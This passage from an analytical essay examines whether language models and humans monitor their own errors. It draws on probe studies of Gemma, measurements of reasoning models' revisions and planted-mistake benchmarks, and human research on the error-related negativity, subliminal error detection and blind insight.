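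The signal transferred unevenly to a second task, in which Gemma judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts in that task predicted its verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.93. A probe trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on the sentence task, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on that task. Yuan and colleagues' probes also transferred badly from maths to science questions, at 0.54 to 0.55. But poor transfer shows a limit of the probe, not necessarily of the model, which could store its verdicts differently for each kind of task and still read them all. Gemma's own error detection is better evidence of generality, and it was also weaker on the sentence task, with a d' of 0.53 on the items analysed.

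### From information to representation

In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues give terms for the difference between the signals that Gemma uses and those it doesn't. Suppose the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line. The spread of their firing rates reflects how much the neurons agree, so it correlates with how reliable the estimate is. That correlation is metacognitive information, whether or not the brain uses it. If the brain uses the spread to decide how much weight to give the estimate, the spread becomes a metacognitive representation.

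By this standard, a high AUROC for a probe shows only that the model contains metacognitive information. Gemma's signal at the line break is a better candidate for a representation, because it affects whether the model rejects an answer.

A system can use a signal without reporting it. Shea and colleagues divide metacognition into two systems. The first is fast, automatic and often unconscious, and it explains why people slow down after errors they don't know they made. The second is slower, relies on working memory and lets people say "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". Shea and colleagues propose that its main purpose is to coordinate people, because two observers judge a faint pattern better together if they can tell each other how confident they are. So a model that gives its confidence as 5 out of 5 might still use an error signal elsewhere, for example by checking a doubtful step more often.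 Yuan and colleagues' comparison with stated confidence would not reveal this.

### Above a process, or about it?

Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative Metacognition* that use is not enough, because a metacognitive process must represent another mental process as well as operate at a higher level than it. The brain constantly scans unattended sights and memories for anything relevant, and shifts attention when it finds something. This system monitors the contents of perception, but it represents things in the world, such as an approaching car, rather than the perception of them.

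Carruthers and Williams give the same explanation for why some monkeys decline hard trials. A monkey imagines pressing each key, foresees a dull wait with no reward, and feels worse about that option than about declining. On this account, the monkey is judging a risk in the world and doesn't need to think about its own uncertainty. Capuchin monkeys rarely declined hard trials when a guess had a 50% chance of success, but began to do so when there were six options and guessing became much riskier. Carruthers and Williams take this as a sign that the difference between species lies in their attitude to risk.

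Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defends a less demanding view. She defines metacognition as the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity. In her view, its basic, procedural form works through feelings such as uncertainty and requires no concept of a mind. In one experiment she describes, infants of 12 and 18 months pointed to the box where they thought an experimenter had hidden a toy, and then searched for it. Because the toy was out of reach, the experimenters could measure how long each infant kept trying, and this varied with whether the infant had chosen the right box. Children can't reliably report what they know until years later.

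Older children can show a split similar to the one between a model's hidden states and its stated confidence. Children of three and a half looked longer at the confident faces on a rating scale when they had remembered correctly, but the ratings they gave did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The children's looking was still behaviour, unlike a pattern that only a probe can read.

Carruthers objects that Proust's view makes metacognition trivial, because the systems that control movement and combine information from the senses also monitor and correct themselves. Proust replies that those adjustments are automatic, whereas metacognitive feelings are conscious and leave the agent free to follow or ignore them. Her reply answers the objection but makes her standard harder for a language model to meet. Gemma's signal influences its verdict, but nothing in the experiments suggests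 that Gemma feels uncertain or can decide whether to act on that feeling.

Evidence from people does not settle the dispute. Carruthers and Williams cite an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues in which people did a task modelled on one given to monkeys and also rated their confidence in words. Performance on the task was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the ratings, and autistic adults did as well as others on the task but worse on the ratings. These results fit the view that declining a hard trial isn't metacognitive. But Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that they would also fit the view that there are two separate kinds of metacognition, roughly as Proust and Shea and colleagues propose.

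### "This is wrong" and "I was wrong"

*Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan's commentary on Proust's earlier book, describes an objection from the psychologist Josef Perner that applies closely to language models. An animal that declines a trial may have judged only that the trial is difficult. Difficulty depends on the animal's abilities, but whether a room seems hot also depends on the person in it, and nobody counts "this room is hot" as a thought about one's own mind. Langland-Hassan thinks Proust has no answer to this. He also doubts that it would help to say that one brain process represents another without concepts, because many processes that guide ordinary movement do that, and swatting a fly would then be metacognitive.

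Gemma's verdicts depend on more than difficulty, but they are still open to Perner's objection. Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal as an assessment of how well the answer fits the question, similar to recognising a name that one could not recall. Gemma can assess anyone's answer this way. A probe trained on its verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts about obviously wrong answers from another source, with an AUROC of 0.84. The verdict may simply be a judgement about books, such as that a certain person did not write a certain book.

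Shea holds that feelings of this kind don't require a thinker to ascribe a mental state to itself, but are more than first-order because they concern the process they regulate. Gemma's case is less clear, because the process that produced the answer had finished before the check began, and the check examined a line of text.

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers accepts that a process can monitor and control other processes without representing them, and he proposes to call such a process executive. He and Proust could therefore agree that a model which uses its error signal monitors its answers, though neither would accept an unused signal as monitoring. They could still disagree about whether a model that uses the signal is thereby aware of itself.

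Langland-Hassan suggests how the two kinds of judgement might be connected. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, he argues that people often learn about their own minds by considering the world around them. To find out whether they believe it is raining, they consider whether it is raining. In the same way, someone could learn the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". The judgement of difficulty is about the question, but it becomes part of self-knowledge when the thinker applies the rule. A model could go from "this answer is wrong" to "I was wrong" if it also registered that the answer was its own. In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, the prompt supplied that information by introducing the text with "Your answer".

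## Do reasoning models' visible revisions meet any of the bars?

Unlike Gemma, which checked its answers because an experimenter asked it to, reasoning models revise their work without being asked, in text that anyone can read. Their revisions are therefore the most obvious candidate for self-monitoring in a language model. But a model can also write "wait" out of habit, so it matters whether revisions are more likely after an error.

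### A second look at the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another language model to find every answer a solution reached along the way, and called the text between two successive answers a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

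The share of reflections that correct an answer depends partly on how many answers are wrong to begin with, so a model with a low share may still notice many of its errors. Suppose 950 of 1,000 reflections start from a right answer and 50 from a wrong one. The model corrects 15 of the wrong answers and replaces 3 of the right ones with wrong ones. Only 1.5% of its reflections correct an answer, but it has changed 30% of the wrong answers and 0.3% of the right ones. That gives a d' of about 2.2, twice that of the system in the thousand-answer example.

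A better test looks at wrong and right first answers separately. Let p now be the share of first answers that are right, and let r and s again be the repair and spoil rates. Then

final accuracy − p = (1 − p) × r − p × s

Since s cannot be negative, r is at least the gain in accuracy divided by 1 − p. The table gives this minimum for two sets of problems, calculated from Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures. MATH-500 is the easier set, and AIME 2025 comes from a hard school competition.

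| Model and release date | MATH-500, wrong at first | MATH-500, repaired (at least) | AIME 2025, wrong at first | AIME 2025, repaired (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (January 2025) | 14.8% | 38% | 66.2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (January 2025) | 15.6% | 29% | 66.9% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 7.8% | 67% | 32.1% | 9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL (April 2025) | 6.9% | 45% | 35.0% | 8% |
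| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 4.8% | 67% | 14.2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (May 2025) | 7.7% | 34% | 33.8% | 8% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 (June 2025) | 6.0% | 50% | 29.6% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 9.1% | 33% | 25.5% | 10% |

On the easier problems, the models corrected a large share of their wrong first answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528 also changed at most 1.7% of its right first answers to wrong ones, since only 1.6% of its final answers on these problems were wrong.

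However, these high figures come from few errors, since DeepSeek-R1-0528 got only 24 of the 500 problems wrong at first. Human checkers also rejected about 6% of the answers the other language model extracted from the solutions. If that model sometimes extracted an intermediate result as a first answer, the reasoning model would seem to have corrected a mistake it never made.

The low figures on AIME are also hard to interpret, because a model that cannot solve a problem cannot repair its answer, even when it detects the error. The repair rate is therefore a minimum for how often the model detects its errors, and on hard problems the true detection rate could be much higher.

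Starting a recheck is a much less reliable sign of error than changing an answer. Six of the eight models stated more answers per solution on MATH-500 than on AIME, so they rechecked more on the benchmark where they made fewer errors. Magistral stated an answer about nine times per solution on MATH-500 and about four times on AIME. This may be because easy answers are quicker to check.

Kang and colleagues also tried to teach two ordinary models to correct their answers. They trained the models on worked solutions and varied the share that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. The chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6% at every share. In another experiment, training on solutions with more reflections raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

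### Changing the plan

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for larger revisions, in which a model abandons one strategy for another in the middle of a solution. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, both from 2024, with reinforcement learning on maths, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. GPT-4o then searched more than a million reasoning traces for changes of strategy, and found them in about 6% of traces. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change of strategy ended in a right answer 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others.

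Much of that gap comes from differences in problem difficulty. About 83% of this model's changes of strategy came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without one. In maths alone, it solved 14% of problems when it changed strategy and 33% when it didn't. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap in maths shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8.

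A gap of 8 points on the same problem still means that changes of strategy tend to occur in attempts that end badly. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that such changes are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction. Their results do show that the changes rarely rescue a solution, but that is a failure of control and provides little evidence about monitoring. A model would produce the same pattern if it changed strategy exactly when it was going wrong but seldom found a better one, or if its changes of strategy caused its failures. Final answers cannot separate these cases because they do not show whether the reasoning was already wrong before the change.

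The pattern also differed between subjects. In crosswords, traces with a change of strategy were right more often than the others (20% against 10%), but the difference was no longer reliable when attempts at the same clue were compared. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by how widely it spread probability over possible next words. Greater uncertainty made a change of strategy more likely in crosswords but less likely in maths.

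It is unclear how far these results apply to larger reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper gives the rate of strategy changes on maths problems as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

The researchers then forced the issue. They had the model answer every question again after a line telling it to reconsider, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in maths rose from 32% to 41%. It turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. This looks selective, but the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones:

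Wrong answers repaired = 50,574 / 216,900 ≈ 23%

Right answers spoiled = 23,500 / 103,100 ≈ 23%

The gain in accuracy is no evidence that the model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. In crosswords, it corrected 7% of its wrong answers and made 62% of its right ones wrong, and accuracy rose slightly only because nine in ten of its first answers were wrong. The model may still have changed wrong answers more often, since some probably turned into other wrong answers.

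### Planting a mistake

Experimenters can plant a mistake in the model's reasoning so that they know the reasoning before a revision is wrong. They also need a matching version without the mistake, to measure how often the model objects anyway. The OLMo-3 experiment in the first section had both.

Every item in *Self-Correction Bench* contains a mistake, so it has no matching version without mistakes. It does show that a single word can strongly affect how a model continues. To probe the "blind spot" described earlier, the experimenter added "Wait" to the non-reasoning models' replies right after the mistake and let the models continue.

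| Questions | Right in the end, own mistake | Own mistake, then "Wait" | User's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| School maths | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder maths | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The models could evidently find most of these mistakes once something made them look, but they did not start the search themselves, as a self-monitoring system must. When the experimenter starts it by writing "Wait", the experimenter is doing the monitoring. "Wait" might also make the models abandon right answers, as the instruction to reconsider did with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

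Reasoning models write "Wait" without being prompted to. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025, began its continuation with "Wait" after 73% of the planted mistakes in school maths, close to OLMo-3's 73.7%. Without a figure for how often QwQ-32B also does this after correct steps, the 73% could reflect either good error detection or a strong habit of writing "Wait".

Training data probably explains much of the difference between ordinary and reasoning models. In five widely used datasets for training ordinary models, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In one dataset written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model got better at correcting maths even though more than 98% of those examples had nothing to do with maths. It may have learned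 something general about checking its work, or just to object more often in every subject.

### Carrying on from a false step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions, replaced one step with a false one, deleted everything after it and had a model continue from there. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 model without reasoning training. In 28% of its 21,238 continuations, the model followed the false step to a wrong answer. In 45%, it reached the right answer without mentioning the false step. In the other 27%, according to an automated judge, it noticed the mistake and corrected it.

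The 27% is probably much too high. The judge's instructions counted a continuation as a correction if the model simply used the right number later on, even if it never remarked on the wrong one. Two human annotators, working separately, classified most of the disputed cases as silent. When Jia and Mu told the judge to accept only explicit corrections, it classified 89% of the continuations with right answers as silent. That leaves explicit corrections in at most 8% of all continuations:

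(1 − 0.892) × 15,336 / 21,238 ≈ 0.08

This stricter version also agreed best with the annotators.

Jia and Mu also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With the original instructions, the judge found corrections in 11% of its continuations on school maths, 46% on exam questions from many subjects and 42% on difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 2%, 36% and 22% for Gemma. The reasoning model followed the false step to a wrong answer in only 3% to 17% of cases. Its correction rates are probably inflated too. There is also no false alarm rate to compare them with, because all seven kinds of edit inserted something false.

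Gemma was less likely to recover from a changed number when the task was harder. After someone changed a number in a school maths problem, it ended up with a wrong answer 4% of the time. In long chains of arithmetic, which were much harder for it, the same kind of change led to a wrong answer 65% of the time.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can recover from an error without visibly revising its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the start of a solution with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. They put this text at the start of a reasoning model's reasoning and let the model continue. On school maths, three models that DeepSeek released in January 2025, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, corrected the error in their reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. But in 55% to 78% of cases,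 the reasoning ended with a wrong result and the final answer was right. In one example, the reasoning arrived at $20 and the answer was $18.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. The effect persisted on new problems that they wrote themselves, which suggests the models had not simply memorised the answers. It also persisted when they hid the question, so the models were not just solving it again from the beginning. But a model that writes out its steps a second time could get 3 + 4 right without registering that it had got it wrong before.

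Qwen3-4B, from April 2025, behaved very differently, openly correcting the error in 43% of the school problems and 82% of the MATH-500 problems. The rate of visible revision therefore varies between reasoning models, even those released a few months apart.

This experiment compared the altered solutions with ones the models had written entirely by themselves, which lacked both the planted error and GPT-5's writing. A fairer control would insert a passage by GPT-5 that contained no mistake.

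### Whose mistake is it?

In all these experiments, someone other than the model wrote the mistake. The model typically would not have made a planted mistake itself, so it already has the knowledge or skill to spot it. Its own errors often come from lacking that knowledge or skill.

Two sets of results suggest that this matters a great deal. In Phan and colleagues' unaltered solutions, the models sometimes reached a wrong result on their own while reasoning. Their final answers corrected it in 0% to 11% of cases, far less often than after planted errors. *Self-Correction Bench* also took real mistakes that models had left uncorrected in maths problems and presented them to the same models as a user's work. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10% of these, compared with 65% of planted mistakes in school maths that were also presented as a user's. Some of the real mistakes came from much harder problems,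 but leaving out the two hardest sources raised the figure only to 12%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it includes only real mistakes that the model had already missed once.

High correction rates for planted mistakes are therefore poor estimates of how often models catch their own. They may be reasonable estimates for random slips, such as miscopying a digit in a sum the model can do.

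A separate question is whether models go easier on work they take to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* tests this most cleanly, because it changes only the apparent author of the mistake. Non-reasoning models corrected far fewer mistakes when the mistakes appeared to be their own, but in reasoning models this gap was small or reversed. In school maths, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, from January 2025, reached the right answer after 92% of its "own" mistakes and 89% of the user's.

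However, the model starts a new reply when the mistake is the user's but continues an unfinished one when the mistake is its own. The paper acknowledges that its design cannot separate these two differences, so the blind spot could come from a tendency to continue a reply once it has begun, and have little to do with who made the mistake.

In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge its own and DeepSeek-R1's flawed reasoning about logic puzzles. QwQ flagged 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning and 44.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. The figures are 20% and 49% without the cases where QwQ ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

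Halder and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards confirming its own conclusions, but the two sets of puzzles were different. QwQ had failed every puzzle in the first set, whereas the second set contained puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 had failed, and QwQ could presumably solve some of those. Suppose it flagged every flawed solution to a puzzle it could solve, and 20% of the flawed solutions to the rest, whoever wrote them. To flag 49% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it would need to be able to solve a share x of the puzzles, where

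x + (1 − x) × 0.20 = 0.49

This gives x ≈ 0.36. If QwQ could solve a little over a third of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 failed, the observed gap would appear without any bias. The experiment also included only flawed reasoning, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

### Four verdicts

The verdicts apply to models at least a year old. The newest one tested, OLMo-3, is from November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

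Reasoning models' visible revisions detect errors better than chance. The best evidence is OLMo-3's "waits", because the two versions compared differed only in the mistake. There is weaker evidence that this also holds for errors models make themselves. In Kang and colleagues' study, models corrected many wrong first answers on MATH-500, and the model with the lowest error rate can have changed very few right answers to wrong ones.

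Reliability depends on what counts as the flag. Suppose 5% of the steps in a solution are wrong, and OLMo-3 reacts to them as it did to planted mistakes, with a hit rate of 78% and a false alarm rate of 37.8% for any revision marker. Then

precision = (0.78 × 0.05) / (0.78 × 0.05 + 0.378 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

Nine out of ten revisions would question a correct step, so a reader of the trace could not treat "wait" as a sign of error. A step that passed without comment, though, would have only about a 2% chance of being wrong. A changed answer is a better sign of error on easy problems, but on hard ones the model repairs too few wrong answers for anyone to rely on it to catch them. False alarms mainly add text and do little harm to the model's answers, since it usually confirms a right answer after checking it. In Kang and colleagues' study, everything after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of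 the output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Nobody has shown that the revisions meet the bar of domain generality. Most of the evidence comes from maths, and changes of strategy were related to uncertainty in opposite ways in maths and crosswords. The task least like the others comes from *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), in which eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to invent trick questions for a psychological test. Only 59 of the first 256 questions (23%) met the rules. The researchers told the models which questions had failed, and had them explain why and try again. The share that passed rose to 44%, but 85% of the new attempts that failed broke the same rule as before. The reasoning models improved no more than the others. Because the models were told which questions had failed, the study tested whether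 they could repair failures, not whether they would have detected them unaided.

Counterfactual dependence gets a partial pass, for planted mistakes. OLMo-3's two rates, 73.7% with the mistake and 25.4% without it, set a minimum for how many of its "waits" depended on the mistake. At worst, every solution that drew a "wait" without the mistake would also have drawn one with it. That still leaves 48.3% of solutions in which only the version with the mistake drew one, so at least

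(73.7 − 25.4) / 73.7 ≈ 66%

of the "waits" after a mistake would not have appeared without it. The other third may have been coming anyway. For revision markers of every kind, the minimum falls to about 52%. These revisions depended on a mistake in the text, which is what the bar asks for, but it was a mistake that the model had not made. A stricter test would take a model's own wrong step, correct only that step, and count how many of the revisions that followed it disappear.

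## Which bars do humans meet?

People are the usual example of self-monitoring, so anyone who sets a bar that people fail has to defend it. Experiments on people also avoid a weakness of planting mistakes in a model's reasoning, because people make the errors themselves. Almost anyone will make errors on an easy task if they have to answer fast enough.

Whether people can detect an error depends partly on what kind it is. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person has the information needed to respond correctly but responds before using it, as when someone mistypes a familiar word. In a mistake, some of that information is missing, as when someone guesses how to spell a word they have never seen. People can in principle detect any slip, but mistakes are hard to detect because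 the missing information is also needed to recognize the error. Most of the evidence that people are good at catching their own errors concerns slips. Many of the errors that experimenters plant in a model's reasoning are also more like slips.

### Catching a slip

In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began experiments in which people made simple choices quickly. They noticed and corrected their errors very reliably, although nobody told them when they were wrong. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews this work. People got worse at detecting errors when the stimulus appeared only briefly, or when the next one arrived soon after they had responded. This suggests that people keep processing a stimulus after they answer, using the same mechanism that chose the answer. Rabbitt compared the process to votes in a committee. The first few votes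 may favour the wrong answer, and the error becomes clear as the rest come in.

People sometimes process late evidence in time to change a response they have already begun. In an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people moved a handle about 20 cm left or right to show which way some dots were drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people still occasionally changed direction, more often from the wrong answer to the correct one than the reverse. They must have been using what they had seen just before they moved.

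Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, recorded this process in the brain. They showed 28 people a series of colour words in coloured type and asked them to press a button for each word unless its meaning matched its colour or it repeated the previous word. The participants pressed anyway on about 43% of the trials when they should have held back. They then reported 68% of these errors by pressing a second button.

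Scalp electrodes picked up a signal that climbs while a person gathers evidence for a decision and reaches about the same height whenever they respond. The signal kept climbing after errors that people went on to report, and it climbed faster when the report came sooner. It faded after correct presses and unreported errors. The typical report came more than half a second after the word left the screen, so people were not simply taking in more of the word. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the later climb reflects evidence that the press was wrong.

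Some of that evidence may come from the medial frontal cortex, a region that becomes more active when two possible actions compete. Starting about 120 milliseconds before an error, a rhythm recorded over this region predicted whether the person would report it. This is a correlation, and showing that the region drives error reports would require disturbing it. In a second group of 12 people, both signals also followed errors in blocks where people were not asked to report them, although they did have to report errors in other blocks.

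Unlike the observer with a single number, these people could conclude they had chosen wrongly. That fits both of the other models Fleming and Daw compare, the postdecisional and the second-order.

### A response within a tenth of a second

The best-known sign of error detection in the brain is the error-related negativity, or ERN. It is a brief dip in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp that begins around the time of a wrong response and peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. Correct responses usually produce a dip too, but a smaller one.

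Researchers have disagreed about whether the ERN occurs when people don't notice an error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found in 2001 that it was equally large after noticed and unnoticed errors. Shalgi and Deouell count eleven studies that repeated this result and six that found a larger ERN after noticed errors. They suggest the result depends on how willing people are to report errors they are unsure about. People who report only the errors they are sure of will leave many half-noticed ones in the "unnoticed" group. When Shalgi and Deouell had people bet on their answers, which gave a stricter measure of awareness, unnoticed errors produced no ERN.

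If the ERN followed errors that people didn't notice, it could be a human counterpart to the error signals that probes find in language models. But its absence after unnoticed errors wouldn't mean that it causes people to report errors. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, the frontal rhythm differed between reported and unreported errors, but the ERN did not.

### Digits that nobody saw

Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, asked whether people can detect an error about something they did not consciously see. They flashed the digit 1, 4, 6 or 9 for 16 milliseconds. Between 16 and 100 milliseconds after the digit first appeared, they surrounded its position with letters, which can stop people from seeing the digit. On a sixth of the trials there was no digit.

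On each trial, people pressed one of two buttons to say whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. They then said whether they had seen a digit, and whether they thought their answer was correct or an error. Two experiments each yielded usable data from 13 people. In the first, people heard an unpleasant sound if they took longer than 550 milliseconds to answer. The second had no such deadline.

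| | Digit seen | Digit unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the digit with 5, first experiment | Well above chance | At chance |
| Comparing the digit with 5, second experiment | Well above chance | Slightly above chance |
| Judging their own answers, both experiments | Well above chance | Above chance |
| ERN, both experiments | Present | Not detected |

When the letters came latest and nearly everyone saw the digit, people correctly judged whether they were right or wrong on 97% of their answers. In the first experiment, about a fifth of those answers were wrong, so 1,000 answers would include 200 errors and 30 misjudgements. The hit rate was therefore at least 85% (170 out of 200, if all 30 were missed errors), and precision was at least 87% (200 out of 230, if all 30 were false alarms). In the second experiment, 97% is much less impressive, because only about 5% of answers were wrong at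 the same delay and someone who called every answer correct would have scored 95%.

People did much worse on unseen digits. With delays of 33 and 50 milliseconds, they called about 66% of their right answers correct in the first experiment and 73% in the second, so their false alarm rates were about 34% and 27%. In a pilot study, most people answered "error" whenever they had not seen the digit, so Charles and colleagues told participants that even a random answer had a 50% chance of being right, and asked them to guess.

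A longer delay makes the digit easier to see and gives the brain more information about it. To separate these effects, Charles and colleagues compared seen and unseen trials that had the same 50-millisecond delay. The ERN appeared only when people said they had seen the digit. It was absent even on unseen trials where people correctly judged whether their answer was right, so those judgements apparently did not rely on it. With 13 people, the experiments could have missed a weak ERN. Magnetic recordings in the second experiment picked up a small, short-lived response to unseen errors, which seemed to come mainly from a different part of the brain.

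### Two ways to doubt an answer

Charles and colleagues propose that people judge their answers with two mechanisms. One is statistical and can work unconsciously. It treats an answer as doubtful when the evidence behind it was weak, like the observer who flags everything close to the boundary. This does better than chance over many trials, but it can never show with near-certainty that a particular answer was wrong.

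The other mechanism works only if the person consciously sees the digit. In the model that Charles and colleagues favour, two routes process the digit at once. The fast, unconscious route can trigger a press before the slower, conscious route has selected the intended answer. If the intended answer then differs from the press, the mismatch produces an ERN. When the digit is invisible, the slower route never selects an answer, so there is no intended answer to compare with the press.

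The two mechanisms differ on counterfactual dependence. Doubt that comes from a mismatch would disappear if the press had been correct, but doubt that comes from weak evidence usually wouldn't, for the same reason that the kitchen scale's flags fail this test. The people Charles and colleagues tested beat chance on unseen digits without the brain response that accompanied their errors on seen ones. These results are therefore direct evidence that humans can beat chance without detecting a particular error.

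The first experiment complicates this. People's answers about unseen digits were at chance, and an observer whose only evidence is a single number can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones when its answers are at chance. Charles and colleagues suggest that people pressed a button before they had used all the evidence, then gathered a little more. If so, their doubts depended on which button they pressed, because the same late evidence would have supported the opposite judgement if they had pressed the other one. Their unconscious monitoring would then have been unreliable but still responsive to the error. The purely statistical account fits the second experiment better, although the paper reports that result inconsistently. According to the results section, people's judgements of their answers were better than the answers would predict, but according to the discussion, they did not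 differ from that prediction.

The conscious mechanism also may not be all-or-none. The ERN appeared when people reported seeing the digit, but among seen digits it grew with the delay. Researchers measure the ERN by averaging many trials, so it could also have been strong on some seen trials and absent on others.

Blindsight also suggests that monitoring is weaker without conscious vision. People with this condition have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) describes an experiment by Persaud and colleagues with a patient known as GY. They used much weaker stimuli in his normal field to make his accuracy about equal on both sides. He said he saw the stimulus on 43% of trials in the normal field and 3% in the blind one.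 The correlation between his bets on his answers and his accuracy was 0.52 in the normal field and 0.30 in the blind one.

### Confidence when the answers are at chance

In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) reported an even stranger case, in which people's confidence tracked their accuracy although their answers were no better than guesses. They pooled eight experiments, with 450 people in total, that used the letter-string task from research on unconscious knowledge. Each person saw 60 or 64 strings, half of which fitted hidden rules, then judged whether each string fitted and rated their confidence in that judgment.

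Scott and colleagues needed people who had learned nothing they could use in their answers. Some of the people with the lowest scores would just have been unlucky, so the researchers selected people on their early answers and analysed the later ones. Selecting on the first half did not work, because those people did better than chance in the second half. Selecting on the first three-quarters left 33 people, whose average d' over the last quarter was −0.06, where 0 is chance. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, with a d' of 0.23 (p = 0.028), about as well as it did for 165 people who had done better than chance.

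These people were right on 50% of the answers they gave with some confidence and on only 42% of the answers they called guesses. If 40 of every 100 answers were guesses, which is close to the real share, then 30 of the 60 confident answers and about 17 of the 40 guesses would be right. If calling an answer a guess counts as flagging it, they flagged 23 of their 53 wrong answers (43%) and 17 of their 47 right ones (36%). Reversing every guess would have raised their score from 47 to 53. They evidently had some information about the strings that affected their confidence but not their answers. Scott and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of implicit error monitoring.

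A model in which one signal drives both the answer and the confidence cannot produce this result under its usual assumptions. But the evidence is limited, because it comes from 33 people who gave only 15 or 16 answers each. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.43 for the confidence score and from −0.29 to 0.18 for accuracy (d'). If their true d' was 0.18, the usual two-to-one ratio of d' to the confidence score would predict a confidence score of 0.09, which is also within the interval for that score. A slight ability to do the task might therefore explain the effect. No direct replication seems to have been published.

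Findings about unconscious processes often depend on this kind of selection, and Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains why that is risky. When two measures are noisy or only loosely related, people with an extreme score on one will tend to be closer to average on the other:

expected performance = r × awareness

Both scores are in standard deviations from the average, and r is their correlation. In Shanks's simulation of 200 people, r was 0.28. The quarter with the lowest awareness scores were 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness, so the formula predicts that they would be only 0.36 below average on performance. A researcher who selected the apparently unaware people would find that they performed well and might wrongly attribute this to an unconscious process.

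Scott and colleagues guarded against the simplest version of this problem by analysing answers that had not been used in the selection. Charles and colleagues had less protection, because they sorted trials by what people said about those same trials. If people sometimes glimpsed a digit and called it unseen, those trials could have raised error detection above chance. Some trace of an ERN should then have appeared too, unless it was too weak to detect. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed Shanks's argument in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them.

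### Judging by feel

Much human confidence doesn't depend on noticing errors. The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that people infer whether they know something, because they cannot look into their memories to check. They rely on cues such as how familiar the question seems or how easily an answer comes to mind, which psychologists call fluency. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney at once and feel sure of it, because they have heard of Sydney far more often than Canberra.

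Cues like these help only when they happen to correlate with accuracy. According to Scott and colleagues, even an image's brightness can affect confidence, and such cues may be unrelated to accuracy. In the letter-string task, a string's familiarity strongly predicts both whether people say it fits the rules and how confident they are. One cue drives both the answer and the confidence, as it does for the observer with a single number.

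A person who doubts her answer because it came slowly follows much the same rule as someone who flags a reasoning model's longest traces, except that she applies it to herself. She would probably have doubted the slow answer even if it had been right.

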